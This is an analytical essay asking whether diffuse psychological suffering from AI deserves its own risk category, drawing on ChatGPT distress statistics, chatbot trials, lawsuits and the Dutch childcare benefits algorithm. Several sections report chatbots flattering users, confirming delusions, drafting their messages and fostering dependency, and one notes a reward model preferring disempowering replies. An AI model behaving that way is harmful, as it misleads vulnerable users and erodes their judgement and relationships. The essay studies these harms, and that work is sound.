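# Should mass suffering caused by AI be a separate category of harm in risk assessment?

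## The question and the terms it needs

AI risk assessment is the practice of estimating what harm an AI system could do, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so that developers and governments can decide what to guard against. Assessors mostly measure severe harm in deaths, injuries and money, usually one incident at a time. But an AI system can also distress a very large number of people over months without causing a death or an incident that anyone could report. Researchers disagree about whether such suffering needs its own category or fits well enough into the existing ones.

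In one hypothetical case, an attacker uses an AI system to plan an attack that injures 60 people in a day. In another, a popular chatbot leaves 60,000 of its users moderately worse off over a year. They sleep badly, feel more anxious and see their friends less, but none of them dies or goes to hospital.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks using a severity table. The table has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and ten columns: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The attack fits under physical harm, at level 2 (injuries without loss of life), or level 3 if the injured count as casualties. No column fits the harm to the chatbot's users. Toxic content might cover a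 few of them if the chatbot had insulted them, but this chatbot flatters people and keeps them up at night. The table does cover other kinds of harm to this many people. If the chatbot had leaked identifiable data about the same 60,000 users, the leak would be at level 3 for privacy.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a wet floor, a chemical plant or a chatbot. Likelihood is the chance that the harm comes about within some period. Severity is how bad it would be if it did. Assessors commonly multiply the two:

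expected harm = probability × severity

Most official definitions of risk include both the probability of harm and its severity. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the two, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Where a hazard has several possible outcomes, assessors weight the severity of each by its probability and add up the results. Saeri and colleagues cite advice from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spend effort in proportion.

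The arithmetic does not obviously favour the attack. Give the attack a one-in-ten chance of happening this year and let one injury count as 1. Its expected harm is 0.1 × 60 = 6. The chatbot is already doing its harm, so the probability is 1, and if each user's bad year is some fraction *h* as bad as an injury, the expected harm is 60,000 × *h*. The two come out equal at *h* = 0.0001. Anyone who thinks a year of moderate distress is worse than a ten-thousandth of an injury should, by this formula, worry more about the chatbot. (The sum assumes that small harms to many people add up against large harms to a few, which some moral philosophers deny.)

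So the formula can handle the chatbot if someone enters a severity for it. Whether anyone does depends on the categories, which determine what assessors collect and therefore what regulators and companies later see. The column's absence seems to come from earlier work rather than a deliberate choice. Saeri and colleagues wanted a scale that would cover psychological harm, and they adapted the best one they could find. Part of that scale came from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's suggested categories of non-material harm were those its annotators had found while coding about 100 reported incidents. Hoffmann and Frase mention psychological harm as something users of the framework could add.

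The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues (a Delphi study polls experts in rounds and shows them each other's reasoning) also gives an example of what happens when a harm has no column of its own. One of its 24 risks was the welfare of AI systems, which experts were instructed to rate by using the civil rights column and adjusting. They found this hard, and several noted that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing more than a judgement about the risk.

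### Harm, suffering and their stand-ins

Harm, in the broad sense, is a setback to someone's interests, such as a broken leg, a lost job or a violated right. Suffering is narrower. It is experience that is bad for the one who has it, including physical pain, distress, fear and despair. If someone's medical records leak and they never find out, they have been harmed but may never suffer from it.

Psychological harm overlaps with suffering but leaves out bodily pain. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as emotional or mental suffering or distress. The threshold is deliberately low, so the term covers everything from passing frustration to mental illness. A system that might cause psychological harm can still count as safe, because in safety engineering a system is safe when the risk it poses is acceptable, and a risk of mild frustration often is.

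Harm also differs in how it is spread over time. Single-event harm comes from one occurrence with a beginning and an end, such as an explosion. Accumulated harm consists of many separate injuries from one source, each of which may be too small to cross any severity threshold (a stated level of harm at which a rule applies). Some accumulated harm is a standing condition, which continues at a certain rate and has no start that anyone could date. The chatbot's effect on its users is of this kind, and likelihood is of little use in describing it. The useful figures are how many people it affects per month, how badly and for how long. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), a study of the psychological risks of chatbots, starts from a US government definition of risk based on the harm that would follow if a "circumstance or event" occurred. The study adds time as a further component.

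*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) proposes a "Trajectory Neglect Thesis", which holds that people who focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents may miss harm that builds up through daily use. It lists possible mechanisms to investigate, including repeated reassurance and selective exposure, but does not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful.

Severity scales mostly measure deaths and money, largely because people can agree on them. Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible, and class pain and suffering as intangible. A third party can verify a broken arm, but someone who sees a child cry at a violent video cannot observe the harm itself or verify it afterwards. CSET's annotators agreed most about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one of their incidents, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following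 a referee's bald head instead of the ball. It is unclear whether this was an inconvenience or caused the referee or the fans distress that counts as harm.

Deaths and financial losses are easy to count, but they are not always good measures of suffering. They track it fairly well in a war or a famine, where whatever kills some people also torments many others. They track it poorly when a harm affects many people but kills no one. The chatbot causes no deaths, and it may even produce a financial gain if lonely users keep their subscriptions. A death count can also overstate suffering, since a person who dies instantly loses everything but may not suffer.

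Financial loss can also overstate suffering. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, describes the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from several companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people reversed the damage. That is more than ten times the $100 billion at which financial loss becomes catastrophic on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, but the crash presumably caused little suffering.

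### Critch and Russell's societal-scale harm

*TASRA*, from June 2023, is also an early attempt to mark the point at which harm to individuals becomes societal-scale harm. Critch and Russell used that term for harm at the scale of a whole society, as distinct from harm at the scale of individual persons. They added that harms to individuals and groups should also count as societal-scale "when sufficiently widespread", but gave no number. Their taxonomy sorts risks by accountability (whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, whether they acted deliberately), so it has no separate branch for how widespread a harm is.

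Critch and Russell's most useful example for this question is lead in food. Small amounts can slowly damage people's mental health even when no single meal contains enough for anyone to notice. The US Food and Drug Administration guards against such dangers through testing and classification, without waiting for someone to fall ill. Critch and Russell pointed out that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms.

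Following the same line of thought, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) later drew 13 categories of risk from 86 academic papers and found that such risks tend to build up gradually rather than arrive as sudden events. Human suffering is not one of the categories. The list mentions suffering only under harms to non-humans, in connection with AI that might become able to suffer. The omission is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the categories for the economy, discrimination and fundamental rights cover much human suffering without naming it.

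### Four meanings of "separate category"

The phrase "sufficiently widespread" does not specify what changes when a harm spreads. At least four answers are possible, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

Mass suffering might have a different moral weight, meaning that suffering spread over many people matters more, or less, than the ordinary sum of the harms. People hold this view if they think that no number of bad nights could outweigh a death, or that preventing intense suffering takes priority over almost everything else.

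Mass suffering caused by AI might have different causes from other harms, and so need different measures to prevent it. In an attack, guards can stop the attacker, disrupt the plan or protect the target. A chatbot's harm arises from the effect of ordinary replies on particular people over hundreds of conversations, and one flaw reaches all of them because they talk to the same system. This harm is hard to find in any single exchange, so *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looks for risk factors. These are eight behaviours, such as a model's claim to be conscious or to have emotions, that annotators can identify in one response and that have a plausible path to psychological harm.

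Mass suffering might need a different way of counting. The chatbot scores zero if we count incidents, but high if we count the people affected, multiplied by how badly and how long they suffer. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), existing frameworks for AI incidents assess each incident by itself. Adding a category for psychological harm does not change this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grades reports from a public database, began with ten categories based on CSET's and then added three more, including psychological harm. It still rates individual incidents, and its maintainers state that it does not capture diffuse harm that builds up across many events.

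Or mass suffering caused by AI might need a different procedure, with its own rules about who must report, what triggers an investigation and who has to act. A reporting duty that begins only when an incident occurs doesn't cover an ongoing condition. The thresholds in current law and company policy mostly describe incidents.

Harm from lead in food is a separate category in every sense except moral weight. Few people would say that brain damage from lead is morally worse than equal damage from a blow to the head. But lead does its harm by accumulating in the body, doctors detect its effects by comparing populations, and regulators limit it in advance.

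### The argument and its rival

The case for a separate category runs like this.

1. Suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, whether or not anyone dies, loses money or has a right violated.
2. A single AI system can cause suffering in very many people through separate injuries that each fall below any severity threshold.
3. Assessments that score single events by deaths, injuries and money give such suffering a low score or none.
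4. Harm that assessors do not score tends to go unmeasured, unreported and unaddressed.
5. Existing categories cannot take in this suffering without losing what makes them work, because they rely on an identifiable event.
6. Therefore risk assessment should treat mass suffering caused by AI as a separate category.

Few people dispute that suffering is bad. Whether AI systems cause it on a mass scale is an empirical question, and the invented chatbot is not evidence either way. The claim about low scores can be checked against the scales themselves, and the table used by Saeri and colleagues supports it. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety frameworks and similarly concludes that they cover harms to people's emotional lives narrowly or not at all. It calls for dedicated frameworks for effects that accumulate.

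Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, attribute the neglect of suffering more to values than to technique, and ask policymakers and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering. They focus on intense suffering, including that of animals and possibly of AI systems. Poor sleep among sixty thousand people is less severe than that, so an assessor could accept all their recommendations and still overlook the chatbot.

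The rival view is that scale only makes a harm larger. On this view, severity already accounts for the number of people affected, so distress in 60,000 users is 60,000 times the harm of distress in one. A European Parliament draft of the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, took roughly this approach. It defined "significant risk" by combining severity, intensity, probability and duration with the ability to affect one person, several people or a particular group. The final Act's list of definitions omits the term. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for scoring AI risk, likewise treats psychological harm as one of several types, including financial and reputational harm, and applies the same notion of risk to all of them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against any sharp line between catastrophic harms and the rest, which is a more general reason to be suspicious of new boundaries.

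Another drawback of a separate category for suffering is that it would overlap with nearly every other category and invite double counting, because people who are injured, bankrupt or under surveillance also suffer. Fearnley and colleagues have a related concern, that "safety" could end up covering, in a phrase they quote from the philosopher John Tasioulas, "Pretty much all values under the sun". They would include psychological harm in safety assessment but exclude broad systemic harms such as the erosion of democracy, which depend on politics and culture and which safety engineers have no good way to analyse.

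Their worked example, however, shows where the rival view is weakest. They propose a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. The assessor writes an undesired event in the middle, with its causes and the preventive controls on the left, and its consequences and the controls that limit them on the right. They choose toxic output from a chatbot as the event, which suits a case they describe in which Google's Gemini told a user to die. It is much less clear what belongs in the middle for the 60,000. An assessor could write "emotional dependence", but dependence doesn't happen at a single moment, so dividing the diagram into before and after means little.

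A defender of existing categories could revise them by adding a column for psychological harm, multiplying by the number of people affected, and dropping the requirement of an incident. The revised categories would probably cover the chatbot. But the defender would be conceding that mass suffering needs a different way of counting, and very likely a different procedure, while still denying that it has a different moral weight.

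## ChatGPT users in mental distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators that they may be planning or intending suicide, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

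ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, by a count that Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, cite. In December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Multiplying gives these numbers of people per week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
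|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. Among 1.2 billion users, the number showing at least one sign could be anywhere from 1.8 million to about 4.4 million.

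The last column is also accurate only if the 2025 percentages still hold, which is doubtful. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, and an OpenAI manager told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that 200 million users joined within two months in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new user count (900 million) but no new percentages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the same month, still used the October 2025 figure for attachment.

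OpenAI also counted messages, and found signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of them and signs of attachment in about 0.03%. These rates are five to seven times lower than the rates among users, presumably because even a distressed person sends many ordinary messages. An assessor who samples messages will therefore find much less distress than one who follows users.

### People in distress and people harmed

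ChatGPT may not have harmed any of these people. Some of them may not even be in distress, because OpenAI's detection system makes mistakes, and when the signs are this rare, even a small error rate can change the count a lot. If 500 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag 400 people correctly and about 300 wrongly. The total is about 700, or 0.07% of users. A system that also catches 80% but wrongly flags 0.06% would report the same 0.07% if only 125 users showed signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but its post gives no error rates.

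The figures can also be too low. The system analyzes only what people type, so it misses people who don't mention how they feel. The three categories also leave out milder problems, such as bad sleep or fewer evenings with friends, which are the only kind the hypothetical chatbot caused.

A larger problem is the missing comparison group. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every human society, so some of its users would be in crisis whether or not they had ever opened ChatGPT. The number that matters for a risk assessment is the difference:

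net number harmed = users × (rate with ChatGPT − rate without it)

OpenAI's figures are equally consistent with ChatGPT increasing or reducing the number of people who show signs of suicidal intent. If 0.14% of the same 1.2 billion people would have shown such signs in a given week without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT accounts for the remaining 0.01 percentage points, or 120,000 people. If the rate without it would have been 0.16%, ChatGPT has spared 120,000 people.

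Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception. Nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, so the rate without ChatGPT is zero. But it is unknown whether the attachment makes people worse off, and distress could easily be its cause rather than its result. A man whose wife has died may talk to ChatGPT every night because he is lonely. In a survey, people like him would make heavy users look lonelier than light users, even if the conversations helped them.

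The weekly figures also don't show how long anyone suffers. The total over a year could range from 1.8 million people, if the same people show suicidal signs every week, to about 94 million, if they are different people each week. Converting the figures into healthy years lost requires knowing which total is closer to the truth.

### Evidence from trials and surveys

Randomised trials deal with the comparison problem, because chance decides who uses the chatbot and how. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a four-week trial that assigned people to different modes of interaction and types of conversation. Their updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, as Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu recount in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they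 chose how much to use it, so the result could also arise because people who are already lonely, like the widower, use chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

Another trial did include a group without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships.

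In a trial of an AI well-being app for students, loneliness fell over the semester both with and without the app, but it fell faster among students who had it, according to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026). They used the app about three and a half days a week. The trial is good evidence for an app built to improve well-being, but weaker evidence for a general chatbot that people turn to in distress.

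The most relevant trial result on flattering chatbots comes from a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues. Participants talked repeatedly over three weeks to a sycophantic AI, meaning one that agrees with and flatters its users too readily. This changed whom they went to for advice and made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. The harm is modest, and the finding applies to the response styles and population studied, but a developer can change how sycophantic a chatbot is for all its users at once.

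Surveys show worse outcomes on average, but their evidence about cause is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a two-wave survey of users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Having two waves lets the researchers see what came first, but they changed a central question between them. In the first wave, people chose one main purpose for using the chatbots, and in the second they rated four purposes separately.

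*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how far chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, summarises studies with conflicting results. Several link AI companionship to more loneliness on average and find a subgroup of users who become more dependent. Two others found that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Researchers who studied an online community of people with AI partners found grief among members when a company replaced one version of a model with another. The replacement is fairly clearly the cause of that grief, and it affects many people at once.

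None of the trials provides much evidence about the people in OpenAI's figures. At a rate of 0.15%, a trial with 183 participants would probably include none of them. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling, from 0.15% to 0.3%, and more than two million in each to detect a rise from 0.14% to 0.15%.

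The trials cast some doubt on large average effects over a few weeks, at least for the uses they studied, but they don't show whether ChatGPT drives tens of thousands of people into crisis every week. One AI system could plausibly cause suffering on a mass scale, but this evidence doesn't establish that it can.

### Looking for the cause in the conversations

When researchers cannot easily observe what happens to users, they can study conversations instead. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four with two members from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to people. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person's beliefs about reality becoming inaccurate, or their judgements and actions no longer reflecting their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's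 elaborate story of persecution. In others, it wrote every message that a user should send to a romantic partner and specified how many hours to wait before sending it.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. If an assistant handled 100 million conversations a day, one in a thousand would be 100,000, so even a much lower rate would affect many people. They also found a few conversations in which harm had visibly occurred. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

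Disempowerment is a harm in the broad sense, but it is not the same as suffering. Someone who believes a flattering falsehood about their spiritual importance may feel wonderful. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, which makes this kind of harm harder to find through complaints. It also suggests how one cause could affect many people, since developers use human preferences in training. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies for training, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

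The share of conversations in user feedback with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, by researchers at Microsoft, measures eight risk behaviours in the chatbot's replies and does not assess the user. The researchers' detector flagged 14.9% of replies in 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion, compared with 1.5% in a broad sample of ordinary conversations.

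Once a reply was flagged for a behaviour, the next reply was also between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to contain the same behaviour. Encouraging attachment was the most persistent. The researchers compared each reply with the average across all conversations, so the pattern could mean that one such reply leads to another or that some users steer every conversation in that direction. They stress that a flag is not evidence that anyone was harmed. Nobody has yet shown which patterns predict a bad outcome for the user, and they call finding this out the most important work still to do.

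### Acceptable replies, harmful course

Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. A reviewer who read any one reply would find nothing forbidden and pass it. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming the same account in slightly better-fitting words. Eventually the user finds it hard to consider any other explanation.

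The example is invented, but Li and colleagues give reasons to expect something like it from chatbots in particular. A social media feed selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. It may also retain information from the previous day's conversation, or use details from helping with a job application when the user asks about a marriage.

If they are right, harm of this kind is more than the sum of many small failures. Repetition can make a claim more believable, and individually harmless details can expose someone's weak points once the chatbot combines them. A later reply can also undo earlier damage. So an assessor cannot measure the harm of a year's use by scoring each reply and adding up the scores. The assessor has to compare how the person was at the beginning and end of the year. Multiplying by the number of people then works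 as well as it does for injuries. The rival view, that scale only makes a harm larger, still holds as long as its defenders count changes in people over time instead of bad replies.

Li and colleagues build on *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), in which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Both works are about harm that builds up gradually. But Kasirzadeh's subject is existential risk, so the smaller harms matter in her argument mainly because they might lead to collapse. In her argument, millions of anxious and isolated people would count as a weakness in society. Li and colleagues think the harm to those people is worth assessing even if society carries on as before,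 and the case for a separate category for suffering depends on that claim.

### What OpenAI added to its tests

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the baseline safety tests for its future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania, in addition to suicide and self-harm, which it already tested for. Emotional reliance is when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

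The tests use conversations that OpenAI selects because a model is likely to handle them badly. On more than 1,000 conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader judged that the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Human clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so it is somewhat unclear what counts as a good reply. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which is a step towards what Li and colleagues ask for.

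At least one company therefore treats emotional reliance as a separate category in its procedure. The scores in that category measure the model's replies, not users' wellbeing, so a model could score 97% while its users grew lonelier, or score badly while they were fine. OpenAI's post also does not give a score below which the company would hold a model back.

### Whether benefits cancel harm

There is decent evidence that chatbots help some people. Besides the student trial, Li and colleagues cite research in which people, over a week, felt momentarily less lonely after using AI companions. If ChatGPT makes ten million people a little less lonely and ten thousand people very ill, an assessor has to decide whether to subtract the benefit from the harm.

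Some decisions are hard to make without subtracting the benefits from the harm. A ban on companion chatbots would remove the comfort they give along with the harm, and a government considering one should care about both. An assessor who recorded only harm would also have to condemn telephone helplines, since some callers presumably feel worse afterwards.

But a net figure can hide severe harm to a few people. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 participants, 900 might improve by one point on a well-being scale, 30 might get worse by 30 points, and the rest might stay the same. The average change would be zero, and the researchers would report no overall effect. Whether small gains to many people can outweigh a severe loss to a few is a question for moral philosophy, and an assessor who reports only the average implicitly assumes that they can.

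A more practical objection is that benefits excuse only the harm that unavoidably comes with them. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update cut the rate of undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. If users still got the same comfort from ChatGPT afterwards, most of those replies had been avoidable. *CoMPASS* makes a similar point about the extreme behaviour it tests for. When a user is cut off from other people and almost wholly dependent on a chatbot, a chatbot that encourages this serves them badly, whichever side is right about companions in general.

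It would be better to record benefits and harms separately, with the number of people affected by each, and let whoever makes the decision weigh them against each other. Assessors would need to do this more often for mass distress than for explosions, because explosions rarely have benefits such as reducing loneliness.

### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

Courts have to decide cause one person at a time, which the statistics cannot do. In early 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that the coordination order does not address whether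 the claims are true. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco at the start of December.

The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicidal thoughts and failed to direct people to help. OpenAI disputes that it is to blame. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company attributed the harm to Adam Raine, who died at 16, at least partly to his misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause another suit over a death while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled only on procedure, not on what caused the death. An earlier case against Character.AI was settled before the court reached the merits.

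Most of these cases reached a courtroom because someone died, so they are a poor sample of the suffering that chatbots may cause. Legal rules can also exclude suffering without physical injury. Mondaq's article describes a suit about online gambling addiction that a federal court dismissed because product liability in New York requires a physical injury. By that reasoning, someone who spent a miserable year with a chatbot would have no product liability claim there. A November 2026 suit against Google tests how far a claim over distress without a death can go in California. It alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot gave a 13-year-old girl a series of psychiatric diagnoses and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She did not attempt suicide. Her claims include infliction of emotional distress and a breach of the state's new law on companion chatbots, according to Common Dreams'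 *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. Google replied that it connects people in crisis with real-world support.

Courts can deal with harm that accumulates, at least when they can examine one plaintiff's life. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor who had used their platforms, and in June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge saw substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of what the posts contained. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about acceptable replies. Meta expects a higher court to overturn the verdict.

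State governments are suing OpenAI on grounds that depend less on harm to any one user. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that the company used flattery and imitated human emotion to build dependency. Because a deception claim concerns what the company told everyone, it fits a harm spread over millions of people better than a claim about one death does. Yet most of the examples in the complaints still involve physical harm or something that could lead to it, such as violence, suicide or dangerous medical advice.

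## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated it in 2020. Over many years the tax authority had reclaimed large sums from tens of thousands of parents, often over small mistakes or missing documents. Families went into debt, some parents became ill, and child protection services took some of their children into care.

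The evidence on chatbots does not show whether they made anyone worse off on balance. In the Dutch case, the state has admitted the harm, counted the people it recognises as victims and set compensation for their distress. The role of AI is harder to establish. An algorithm made only some of the decisions that ruined these families, although Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) presents the affair as discrimination through the unregulated use of algorithms.

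### How the model chose families

*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, gives the official description of the algorithm. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran a risk classification model every month before paying out childcare and rent benefits. The model gave each application, and each change to an existing one, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain mistakes. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials then checked by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for that month.

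Staff drew up a list of indicators in 2013, and the tax authority used those that helped predict mistakes. For childcare benefit, the indicators included income, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, the number and ages of the children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Parents who paid a small share of the childcare bill often scored higher, because officials had found more mistakes in such applications.

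The model was "self-learning" in a limited sense. Staff gave it thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect, and it weighted each indicator by how well that indicator separated the two groups. Staff later added new examples, including cases the model had selected and some picked at random. The ministry admits that officials sometimes cut a benefit wrongly because documents had gone missing. If staff added those cases as examples of incorrect applications, the model was trained partly on the tax authority's own mistakes.

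One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, but never enough by itself to get an application selected. The indicator's weight fell as the model received more correct applications from foreigners, and the tax authority removed it for childcare benefit in October 2018. The data protection authority ruled that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory.

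The ministry later found that a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, could be linked to nationality, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The tax authority used it to tell how long someone had been in the country. The same letter reports that officials manually checked about 79,000 people selected by the model between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented.

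### How a check became a debt

Selection itself did some harm, because the tax authority did not start or increase payments until an official had finished the check. New applicants could wait several months for their first payment, which the ministry acknowledges could put them in financial difficulty. People who already received the benefit kept getting it, but had to wait for any increase they had requested.

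The official who handled the case compared the application with the legal requirements and could ask the parent for evidence, but did not know the score or the reason for the check. Until the end of 2019, the tax authority applied the law strictly, so an official could stop the benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or the parent had failed to pay a small part of the bill. For example, a mother who received €10,000 in a year and paid €200 too little of her own share could owe the state the full €10,000.

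The debt could then grow. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the tax authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. The outlet is partisan, but the article follows a court judgment closely. The tax authority also deducted her debts from her other benefits. In 2017 it began seizing part of her wages, which left her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute this.

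Another mother, Leysner, told the journalist Heikkilä that the ordeal took nine years of her life. The stress of the tax bill and her own mother's cancer drove her into depression and burnout. She separated from her children's father, and on some days her son went to school with a hole in his shoe.

The model influenced which families suffered, but the law, as officials applied it, largely determined how badly. Without the model, officials enforcing the same strict rules would have chosen families in some other way and ruined many of those instead. If the tax authority had kept the model but reclaimed only what people owed, the selected families would have suffered delays and mostly modest corrections. The model also cannot have directly selected the mother in the court case for every year in dispute, because it handled only provisional payments from 2013 onwards and the reclaims against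 her went back to the 2007 benefit year.

The state's criteria for recognising victims do not mention the model. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five signs that officials treated a parent with bias, such as stopping the benefit without an individual assessment or rejecting it over the slightest irregularity. When the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, debated its inquiry into the affair, one member summarised the findings as a failure of the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the courts.

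The ministry has reasons to describe the model's role as small, though, and it has been wrong before about how the model was used. In December 2021 it told parliament that fraud investigations within the benefits service had not used the model. Four months later it reported that a team screening cases for those investigations had received the scores, and that officials had also used them to select addresses for other projects. A high score could therefore expose a family to scrutiny well beyond the original check.

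### Counting the victims

By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Assessments were almost complete, so the number of recognised victims should not change much unless many appeals succeed.

It may still be far too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources close to the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The ministry called this incorrect and said its records show which letters the tax authority sent, but not whether or how parents replied. It said only a full reassessment of every parent could settle the matter, but it has ruled out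 a reassessment because of the distress and delay this would cause.

The figure is also too low because it counts only the parents who applied for the benefit. In spring 2022, the state had recognised about 24,000 parents, who had more than 63,000 registered children. An assessor counting everyone who suffered would have to include many of those children, as well as partners.

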